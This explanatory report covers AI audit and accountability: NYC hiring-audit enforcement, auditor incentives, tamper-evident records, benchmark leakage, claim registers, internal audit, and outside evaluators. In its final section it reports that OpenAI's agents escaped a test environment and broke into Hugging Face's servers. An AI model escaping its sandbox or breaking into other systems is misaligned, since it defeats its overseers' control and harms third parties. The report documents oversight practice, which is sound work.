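In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. Two accounts of the report come from firms with an interest in the subject. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is advice to clients from the law firm DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt wrote *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under Local Law 144 and produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

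DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. These are only potential violations, and one company could account for several. But the 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, of employers that had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing and may have had more to hide.

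DCWP had the duty to find such problems and could have obtained the expertise. According to DLA Piper, its reviewers didn't use the agency's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. They mostly waited for complaints. Relying on complaints puts the burden on applicants, who often don't know that a tool has scored them and can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Those who do complain may not get through. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

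DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But an agency that rarely looks for violations and loses most of its callers would have little evidence either way. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and help from the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate, which could show how recruiters use a score in practice.

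DCWP refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations, though it may look at some. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's findings, the law allows DCWP to investigate on its own initiative, but it seldom does. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

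In March 2026 the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, proposed cutting DCWP's budget from $81.7 million to $74.7 million. Streetsblog New York City's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026) reports an official's testimony that a complaint took six months to become an investigation. By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Mamdani had expanded the agency's budget and staff, and it had a new division for research and analytics. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC, and one of his early priorities is algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn he set out a city AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws.

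With more analysts, DCWP should get better at reading audits. The analysts could also look for employers that should have an audit but don't, if the agency drops its objection to searching. But a larger staff won't give the city authority over developers based elsewhere, or give employers a reason to publish bad results.

### Paying the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit, but the employer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. A firm that charges $40,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for five years could lose $160,000 in future fees by upsetting the client in the first year. It can avoid that without falsifying anything, by accepting the client's test data or not asking about the cut-off score.

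It is hard to judge how often auditors do this in New York. One auditor states in its reports whether a tool has passed. Gerchick and colleagues found that it passed tools even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and they found no published report in which it failed one. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have chosen not to publish the failures. Environmental regulation provides firmer evidence. Wright and colleagues note that researchers in that field have caught both companies and their third-party auditors reporting false pollution data.

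The easiest remedy is disclosure. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors of leading AI companies to disclose their financial relationships. A reader could then give less weight to an auditor that earns half its income from one client or also sells that client advice. However, disclosure leaves the incentive in place. Where clients pay every auditor, a reader can't choose between auditors by whether clients pay them, so the share of income from each client would be more informative. In New York, 3.4 per cent of audits don't even identify the auditor.

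A contract can also set a fixed fee, payable whatever the auditor finds. This rules out a bonus for a pass and costs almost nothing, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client in order to be rehired. A contract for several years that the client can't cancel would weaken that incentive, but it could tie the client to an incompetent auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't try auditors until it finds an agreeable one. These terms would be stronger if they required the auditor to send every completed report to the regulator, because a client could no longer pay for three audits and publish only the best. Some clients might then avoid audits altogether, so this works only if somebody checks who needs one.

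Auditors may also hope for a job with the company they are auditing, or have friends from a previous job there. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods during which people who leave either side can't work for the other. These periods would shrink the pool of available experts in a field that already has few. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 audit firms in New York, and three of them produced 56 per cent of the reports. A long waiting period would also discourage engineers from trying audit work, since it would delay their return to industry.

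A more thorough remedy is for someone other than the employer to choose the auditor. Employers could pay into a fund, which a public body would use to pay auditors it assigns from an approved list. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the employer. But the public body would need to know which auditors understand which tools, and employers and audit firms would have a reason to lobby it. Assigning auditors at random would make the process less vulnerable to lobbying, but it might match a specialist in video interviews with a tool that reads CVs. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

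All these arrangements work better if somebody checks the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing and accreditation, and an overseer could also repeat a sample of audits from the original data. Fines alone would have to be very large to deter false passes. If the overseer repeats one audit in ten and catches every false pass, an auditor who expects $200,000 in future fees from a false pass would be deterred only by a fine of more than $2 million. Few small firms could pay that, so the threat of losing a licence is more practical. The overseer also needs skilled staff who use these powers properly, as the reviews of the 32 companies show.

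Financial auditing is the usual model for these proposals. It has the same conflict of interest, since companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but it gives auditors more access and requires more of them. Financial auditors routinely see confidential records, whereas Brundage and colleagues find that even the best outside assessments of AI don't draw extensively on non-public information. Financial auditors must also reach a conclusion about each set of accounts. An auditor under Local Law 144 only has to report rates and ratios, so employers and software companies can supply their own conclusions. One developer wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't include applicant numbers.

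*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) would make hiring audits more like financial audits by having auditors judge a tool against written criteria. Lam and colleagues, who carry out such audits themselves, based their criteria for Local Law 144 on the text of the law and their own experience. They didn't want to rely on ratios alone, because ratios miss some of the ways a tool can discriminate. If one auditor reaches the wrong conclusion, written criteria let a second auditor show this from the same evidence. The criteria have to be demanding, because job seekers would probably trust a "pass" more than a table of results. A rule that counted only applicants of known sex and race would let a tool pass based on results for a small fraction of the people it had judged.

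## Producing the evidence while the system is built

An auditor who arrives after a system is on sale can examine only what the developer kept, and some evidence has to be recorded while the system is being built. For example, nobody can show in 2027 that a model built in 2025 was not trained on its test cases unless somebody recorded its training data and its test cases at the time. This record, called the audit trail, is convincing only if any later change to it can be detected.

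### What to record at each stage

A small lender, for example, builds a model to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments within a year. It wants to claim that the model's error rates for borrowers under 30 and for older borrowers differ by less than two percentage points.

| Stage | What the lender records | What a checker can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and consent | Where the loan records came from, which ones it left out, and its legal basis for using them | Whether the model learned from a borrower who had objected |
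| Labelling | The rule for "seriously behind", and who settled doubtful cases | Whether the rule favours one age group |
| Splits | Which loans it used for training, for choosing between versions, and for testing | Whether a test case was also a training case |
| Code and settings | The code, software libraries, settings and random seed | Whether somebody else can repeat the training |
| Training runs | Every run and its result, including abandoned ones | How many attempts it took to get a good figure |
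| Model versions | Each model file, and the run that produced it | Whether the lender uses the model it tested |
| Test runs | Every prediction and correct answer, as well as the totals | Whether the sums are right and no cases are missing |
| Deployment configuration | The cut-off score, and the rules for blank fields | Whether the lender uses the model as it tested it |

Small choices at these stages can change the result. If the lender counts borrowers on an agreed payment holiday as up to date, and its staff mostly offer holidays to older customers, older borrowers will look more reliable. If the lender splits the data by loan, a customer with two loans can end up in both the training set and the test set. An input such as "number of reminder letters" reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict, because the lender sends those letters only after a borrower has missed a payment.

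Recording should continue after launch. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey with 313 respondents, suggests that teams would improve traceability most by logging each live prediction with its input data and the model version.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A lender could rewrite any of these records after a bad result, so it needs a way to show that it hasn't. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the 64-character hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the lender gives an outsider the hash of its test list, the outsider can tell if the lender later swaps the list.

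To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. For a timestamp, the lender sends the file's hash to an outside service, which adds the date and signs both. This proves that the file existed by that date. A date from the lender's own clock would not prove this, because the lender can set the clock back.

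Each entry in a log can also include the hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so one outside timestamp on the newest entry protects the whole log. Git, which most teams use to keep versions of their code, links versions this way. But a team can rebuild the entire history with new hashes, and nobody will know unless an outsider has kept an old hash.

Hashes, signatures and timestamps don't make a record true. If a clerk enters the wrong repayment date, the hash protects the wrong date. A signature doesn't show that the signer checked anything, or that nobody stole the key. A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A lender could timestamp ten test plans with ten different thresholds and later produce the one it met. Lodging a single plan with an outsider prevents this. A hash also can't show that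 a model came from the training data in the log. To establish that, a checker has to repeat the training or rely on a cryptographic proof of it.

### Bills of materials

Many developers build on data and models from elsewhere, so they need other people's records as well as their own. Manufacturers list the parts of a product in a bill of materials, and software companies use such lists to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to machine learning. The publisher of a dataset issues a credential, a signed set of statements about the data. The publisher of a model signs a bill of materials that lists the datasets and contributors. The bill can include an address from which software fetches each dataset's credential.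 If the data turn out to be biased, their publisher can revoke the credential, and anyone who looks up the model can see the problem even if the model's developer has done nothing.

The sample credential in Barclay and colleagues' paper has two entries: a hash of the data and the statement "Data Ethically Sourced: YES". Anyone with the data can check the hash, but they have to trust the publisher that the data was ethically sourced. The researchers acknowledge that the system is useful only to people who trust the publisher.

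They built a working demonstration around one of Google's example models, with partly simulated records, but did not evaluate it with users. Their format for the bill has no field for a hash of the model file, so a developer could replace the model and the bill would still appear valid. The lender should add that hash and the hashes of its loan data and of any credit scores it bought from another company.

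### How test sets lose their value

A test shows how a model does on new cases only if those cases were not in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four public base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions and, in one case, a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

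The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The new scores are not estimates of ability, because a model may be able to solve leaked questions unaided. ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked HumanEval problems, but its score on that benchmark dropped from 100 per cent to under 4. The correction can also miss leaks, because it counts only exact copies. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems, but only 6 per cent of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, probably because the reference solutions differ.

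Widely used public tests are especially likely to leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of leakage. It later estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, so a test with little leakage can still be a bad one.

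A test set also becomes less reliable when a team keeps using it to choose between versions, even if no test case enters the training data. Suppose the true gap between the lender's two age groups is exactly two points in every version, and each test has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly supporting the claim that the gap is smaller. If the team tests 20 versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Versions of the same model share many mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but still higher than for a single test.

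Developers can tune a model towards a well-known benchmark in much the same way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated Lo and Lo's experiment, which makes small changes to 89 coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 83.8 per cent of the original tasks and 68.0 per cent of the altered ones. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

### Keeping a test sealed

The usual protection is to have somebody outside the development team hold the test set. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a strict version for AI that reads microscope images of tissue. The test images come from hospitals that contributed nothing to the major training sets, and part of the test set stays private permanently. Developers upload their models to an isolated server, which limits how often they can submit because each score reveals a little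 about the answers.

Developers of commercial models are often unwilling to hand them over. The custodian can send the questions through the developer's online service instead, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the developer then receives them in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, which requires trust, or both sides can use sealed hardware. Another option is to write new questions for each test, although *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that these soon enter training data once public. OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove test files from their training data, but only if they search for it.

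Readers also need to know who paid for the test. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with hidden questions. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), OpenAI funded the benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced its score on it. People should have been able to take the funding into account when they first saw the score, even though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions.

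Sealing the questions doesn't prevent selective reporting, so the lender should also timestamp a test plan in advance. The plan should include how many versions the lender will test and how it will treat missing data. If the lender has to change the plan later, it can add a dated explanation.

### How many teams keep such records

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021), in *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, were among the first to measure this. They searched Google and Google Scholar for work published since 2016 on topics such as robustness, fairness and auditability. They drew 14 practices from 13 sources, including the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, and added them to an existing catalogue for engineers. The new practices include keeping audit trails, testing training data for social bias, and having outsiders audit the application.

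They then surveyed practitioners for three months and received 103 responses, of which 42 were complete enough to use and came from people in machine learning teams. Adoption was low overall. It was lowest for security, and also low for risk assessments and outside audits. Teams did better at agreeing on values and on a process for settling trade-offs. The respondents rated themselves, and with only 42 of them, the true figure behind a reported 50 per cent could be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent.

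Practice has improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Studies from before 2023 often found no documentation of matters such as fairness testing, whereas later ones describe standard procedures and, in some companies, staff whose performance targets include good documentation. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports a survey, carried out with the consultancy McKinsey, in which companies' responsible AI practices averaged 2.3 on a four-point scale in 2025, up from 2.0 in 2024. At level 2 a company is still introducing the practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The survey covers business leaders outside China and doesn't show how many companies could produce the records in the lender's table.

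### Linking requirements to automatic tests

Teams are more likely to keep records if their software makes them automatically. Forster, Schilling and colleagues built a certification scheme on this idea with CertX, a Swiss certification company, drawing on 38 laws, standards and guidelines. They presented it in *AI Assessment in Practice* at SAIA 2024, a symposium on AI assessment. The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", which are the processes, documents or tests that meet an objective. For example, to meet the objective of defining how to measure performance, an applicant must choose and justify metrics and state the results it expects on the training, validation and test data.

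The scheme keeps all this in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Each objective's entry lists its means of compliance, with the stage of development, level of risk and approval status. A certifier copies the whole set for each new customer. A separate pipeline stores versions of the code, settings and data. When somebody changes the code or the data, the pipeline retrains the model, repeats the tests and saves the results. If the lender changed its rule for payment holidays, for example, new test results would appear alongside the change.

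Forster and colleagues tried the methods on two real uses, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that the trials show the scheme is effective, but they don't report how many requirements the systems met, what faults the tests found or how long the work took. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, give figures for a separate example, a model they trained on public images of skin lesions. They simulated camera noise and changes in lighting, and average accuracy ranged from 72.6 per cent with slightly altered brightness to 67.5 per cent with the strongest combination. They didn't state what accuracy the model had to reach, so the results don't show whether it passed. The published results show that the tools can produce evidence, but they don't show that the scheme can be used to distinguish good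 systems from bad ones.

As presented in 2024, the scheme did not yet cover fairness or privacy, so it could not have been used to assess the lender's claim. The lender could add its two-point limit as an extra objective with an automatic test. But if a pipeline runs that test on the same cases after every change, developers will gradually fit the model to those cases and the results will become less reliable. The automatic runs should use the cases set aside for choosing between versions, and the lender should save the sealed test for the final model.

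### The smallest useful file for the loan model

The lender can make its predictions before anyone knows the answers, since an outside custodian is little help when the test cases are the lender's own loan records, which its staff need every day. In December 2024 it finishes the model and timestamps the model's hash. From January to June 2025 the model scores every application, while staff decide on loans by the old rules without seeing its output. Each evening the lender timestamps the hash of that day's predictions. By the end of June 2026 it knows which borrowers fell seriously behind within a year.

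Suppose staff granted 5,000 loans to each age group. The model was wrong about 500 of the younger borrowers (10.0 per cent) and 475 of the older ones (9.5 per cent). The gap is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.7 to 1.7, so the evidence supports the claim. With only 1,000 loans in each group and the same error rates, the interval would run from −2.1 to 3.1 and the test would be inconclusive.

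| In the file | What a checker does with it |
|---|---|
| The claim and test plan, timestamped December 2024 | Confirms that the lender fixed the metric, groups and limit in advance, and named one model |
| The hash of the model and its settings, including the cut-off score, with the same date | Compares it with the hash of the model in use now |
| Every prediction, with the loan number and age group, and the daily timestamps | Looks for missing loans by comparing the list with the lender's accounts |
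| The repayment outcomes and the labelling rule | Compares 50 of the outcomes with bank statements |
| The calculation | Repeats it |

The file leaves out the code, the training data and the training runs. They may matter for other claims, or the law may require them, but this claim doesn't need them, because the model can't have been trained on outcomes that didn't exist yet. The disadvantage is the 18-month wait. A lender that can't wait could test the model on old loans, but it would have to add the data splits and every training run to the file, and a checker would have to trust that the records were complete.

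If the lender lost track of 50 younger borrowers, the missing outcomes could put their group's error rate off by up to one percentage point. A small gap in total errors can also hide a large difference in how many of those errors harm borrowers. Of the 500 errors on younger borrowers, 400 might involve people who repaid but whom the model would have refused, compared with 200 of the 475 errors on older ones. A checker can see this only because the file contains individual predictions. The file can't show whether the claim holds for applicants whom staff turned down, because they have no outcomes to check.

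### Small teams and unread records

The lender's file is cheap to produce. Its ten thousand predictions take up very little storage, and the main expense is perhaps a week of staff time and a few days for an outside checker. A full certification scheme such as SAIA takes more work. Checking its 260 means of compliance would take one person more than three weeks at half an hour each, not counting time spent fixing problems. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, the most common obstacles to responsible AI work were gaps in knowledge (59 per cent) and budget (48 per cent), and small teams are likely to be short of both.

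A small team should therefore keep the evidence needed for the claims it intends to make. It should also keep a few records that nobody can recreate later, especially the splits and the abandoned training runs, since software can log these automatically. Keeping everything forever is unwise even when storage is cheap. The prediction log, for example, describes the finances of 10,000 people, and a thief could exploit that information. The lender should set a date for deleting the log, after which the hashes will remain but nobody will be able to repeat the calculation.

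Keeping more records doesn't help if nobody uses them. Deng and colleagues found that it was often unclear who was responsible for documentation, that teams struggled to keep it up to date as models changed, and that some practitioners feared it would become a compliance exercise. Errors can remain for years in a record that nobody reads, and the amount of documentation may reassure a buyer who hasn't read it.

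The best remedy is to make some decision depend on the record. The lender's installation software could block any model whose hash doesn't appear in a completed test record, so a missing record would stop a release. Once a quarter, a colleague who did not work on the model could also try to reproduce one published figure from the file alone. If the colleague can't, an outside auditor probably can't either, but the lender can look for the missing pieces while the people who built the model still remember where they are.

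## Managing claims from approval to withdrawal

Good records can show that a claim was true when the developer tested it. Somebody still has to decide whether to publish the claim, notice when the product changes, and withdraw the claim once it stops being true. Companies easily lose track of their claims, because sales staff copy good figures into brochures and tenders, and the engineers who measured them may never learn where they are used.

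### A register of public claims

Suppose an airline wants to advertise that its chatbot gives wrong information in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations about refunds. Before publishing, it enters the claim in a register, a list of every public claim it makes about its AI systems.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Wrong information in fewer than 1 in 100 refund conversations", with the full test details attached |
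| Owner | The head of customer support, by name |
| Evidence | 1,050 conversations from January, of which refund specialists judged 3 wrong (95 per cent upper bound: 0.7 per cent) |
| Decision | Approved 2 February, after the reviewers struck out "and baggage" |
| Where it appears | Website, two brochures, a tender to a travel agency |
| Valid while | The model, instructions, filters, refund rules and customer groups stay the same |
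| Expires | 31 January next year at the latest |
| Recheck budget | 210 hours a year |

The claim has one owner because members of a team can each assume that a colleague is watching it. She needs the authority to withdraw the claim, and the product team must tell her about changes before making them. If she leaves, the airline appoints another owner or withdraws the claim.

The reviewers are a statistician and a lawyer. Neither reports to the head of the chatbot team, who has promised a launch date and wants a good figure to announce with it. They read the test plan and the raw results rather than a summary, and consider how a customer would understand the claim. They struck out "and baggage" because the test covered only refunds. A company of five people can't separate the roles this way, but it can pay an outsider to spend a day on the review.

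The review is useful only if the reviewers can refuse a claim. The airline doesn't publish a claim that nobody has approved, so a busy reviewer can't let one through by failing to reply. Only the chief executive may overrule a refusal, and must do so in writing with a copy to the board. After a refusal, the airline can still launch the chatbot without stating its error rate. But if managers relied on the claim when they judged the chatbot fit to launch, the refusal should stop the launch too.

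The approval should include the recheck budget because that budget limits how many claims a company can keep testing. At three minutes a conversation, one test of this claim takes about 52 hours, so 210 hours covers four tests a year. A company with 20 such claims would need more than two full-time readers. If it can't pay for them, it should publish fewer claims.

### Internal audit

A well-kept register can still be incomplete, for instance if sales staff make claims that nobody records. In large organisations, internal audit is responsible for finding such failures. It examines how well the organisation's controls work and reports to the board.

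Internal auditors check whether testers and compliance staff have done their work properly. A tester measures how often the chatbot gives wrong refund information, while a compliance officer works out what consumer law requires and helps the airline meet it. The auditor might trace ten register entries back to the raw results, then search the brochures for claims that aren't in the register. The auditor shouldn't design the procedure, because they would later be judging their own work.

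Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine the choices facing companies that build the most capable models. First, the head of internal audit should report to the board or its audit committee, and the auditors' pay and career prospects shouldn't depend on launches. Engineers who move into audit need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped to build.

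For the scope, Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels. The middle column applies them to the airline.

| Level | What the auditor might check | How the findings last, and the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the refund test detects the errors that customers meet | Date fastest, cost most |
| System | Whether the logs capture every conversation and staff act on alerts | Last longer, cost less |
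| Governance | Whether anyone has overruled the reviewers, and whether the board heard | Last longest, cost least |

An auditor who looks only at the bottom row, governance, can't tell whether the filters work. That row is tempting because an auditor can cover it with interviews and documents.

A company can employ its auditors, hire a firm to supply them, or mix the two. Employees know the systems and can see secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may not believe them. Outsourcing is quick to set up and looks more independent, but the firm knows less about the technology and may also sell advice to the company. The British bank Monzo started with outsourced auditors in 2018, moved to a mixture, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. Gomez and colleagues think an AI company stays most flexible with an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists. The specialists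 can examine the less sensitive material, while only the head of audit sees the rest.

How much the auditors can conclude depends on what they can access. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, and written procedures let auditors judge whether the controls are well designed. To find out whether people follow those controls, they need interviews, incident records and walk-throughs. For claims about a model, they also need technical material such as logs and test results, which is the most dangerous to leak. A company can limit that danger by restricting how much auditors see and for how long. OpenAI did this when it let the evaluation group Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. If the company refuses all technical access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can give only limited assurance.

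Across industries, auditors typically return to high-risk areas once a year and to low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI models are released roughly 110 days apart, so an annual audit would miss two models out of three. They suggest keeping the annual cycle for governance and stable systems, and examining models and fast-changing controls more often. For unexpected events, they suggest a narrower review lasting six to eight weeks. Every extra audit takes engineers and safety staff away from their work, which is a reason to reserve frequent audits for the riskiest areas.

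### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can also pay an outside certifier to examine its procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certificate means that the certifier examined this system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. Certificates of this type normally last three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year.

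The certificate gives no error rate for any model, and the standard sets no maximum. An airline could hold one while its chatbot gave wrong refund information in 1 conversation in 20, provided the airline had assessed that risk and accepted it under its own criteria. A buyer can reasonably take the certificate as a sign that somebody is responsible for the risk and that there is a complaints procedure. The buyer should still read the scope, which may leave out the product on offer, and ask for test results on the version for sale.

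Security certificates have similar limits. Gomez and colleagues note that leading AI developers display ISO and SOC 2 certificates on their websites, but found little evidence in late 2025 that anyone was checking whether those developers complied with their own safety frameworks.

### When a claim expires

Most claims stop being true because something changed, so an expiry date is a backstop. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

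A conclusion can be limited in advance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so it does not apply to any more capable one. METR also committed to revising its review if Anthropic's updated report changed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

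For the airline's chatbot, four kinds of event should trigger a recheck:

- **A new model version.** This includes one that the supplier installs, so the contract should require notice.
- **Changed prompts or filters.** A single new sentence in the chatbot's standing instructions can alter answers on unrelated subjects.
- **A new user group.** New customers may ask different questions, or need different answers to the same ones.
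- **An incident.** One wrong answer doesn't refute "fewer than 1 in 100", but a report that the chatbot always gets one type of ticket wrong may reveal a group that the test missed.

When a trigger occurs, the owner must decide what to do about the claim, but doesn't always have to run a new test. In March the airline adds a filter that replaces any answer containing a card number with the helpline number. The owner **keeps** the claim without retesting, because a helpline number isn't wrong information about refunds. As a precaution, an engineer runs the filter over the 1,050 saved conversations and finds that it would have blocked two correct answers. If the airline had claimed that the chatbot "answers correctly in more than 99 in 100", those two would count as failures, raising the total from three to five, the most allowed in a test of this size.

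In June the supplier replaces the model. The January results came from the old model and provide almost no evidence about the new one, so the owner suspends the claim and has it **retested**. She uses 1,050 new conversations because engineers have since adjusted the instructions to fix the three known errors. The specialists find four wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 0.9 per cent, and she reinstates the claim with a new date. If they had found six, she couldn't simply have repeated the test, because each repeat gives a bad chatbot another chance to pass by luck.

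In September the airline takes over a smaller carrier and opens the chatbot to its passengers. They have different refund rules and account for 30 per cent of refund conversations. In a test of 200 conversations with them, the chatbot gives 14 wrong answers, or 7 per cent. If the rate for the original customers is still 0.4 per cent, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 7, or about 2.4 per cent. The claim has to be **withdrawn**, because even if the new passengers' true rate is only 4 per cent, near the bottom of the 95 per cent interval, their conversations alone bring the overall rate to 1.2 per cent.

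Limiting the claim to the original customers won't make it usable immediately. The airline added the second set of rules to the chatbot's instructions, so the chatbot may now confuse the two sets, and the narrower claim needs its own test. Meanwhile, the owner uses the register to find every copy of the old claim. She removes it from the website and brochures and writes to the travel agency, which may have chosen the airline partly because of that figure. If the product team had told her before the launch, the airline could have run the 200-conversation test first and kept serving the new passengers by telephone until the chatbot was ready.

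### Staff who talk to outside evaluators

A claim's owner can recheck only what she knows about, and outside evaluators often learn what she doesn't know from employees. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 was about how freely employees may talk to outside evaluators.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, and made the safety researcher Tomek Korbak their main technical contact. On 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

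In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had made public, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that they had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with the outside evaluators. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traces the investigation to a 1 September press article about a new model's design. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had hired to help with the inquiry. It told the Journal that staff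 had no approval to use Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replied that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises their letter, in which the three wrote that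 they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers can't easily prove that they leaked nothing. Korbak also says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but it would matter a great deal if true, because an evaluator who hears of no problems may conclude that there are none.

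The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with external safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) already forbade retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, including about safety. Before answering an evaluator's question, an engineer also needs to know which subjects she may not discuss, which channels she may use, and whom to ask when she is unsure. With written rules, a company could point to the rule an employee broke, and an employee who followed the rules would have a defence.

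The two companies have since set different default rules for communication between their staff and outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic's staff should share information with the team unless it falls into an excluded category, such as the design of models. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports Apollo Research's description of the terms, under which assessors may talk freely only to employees on an approved list and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them.

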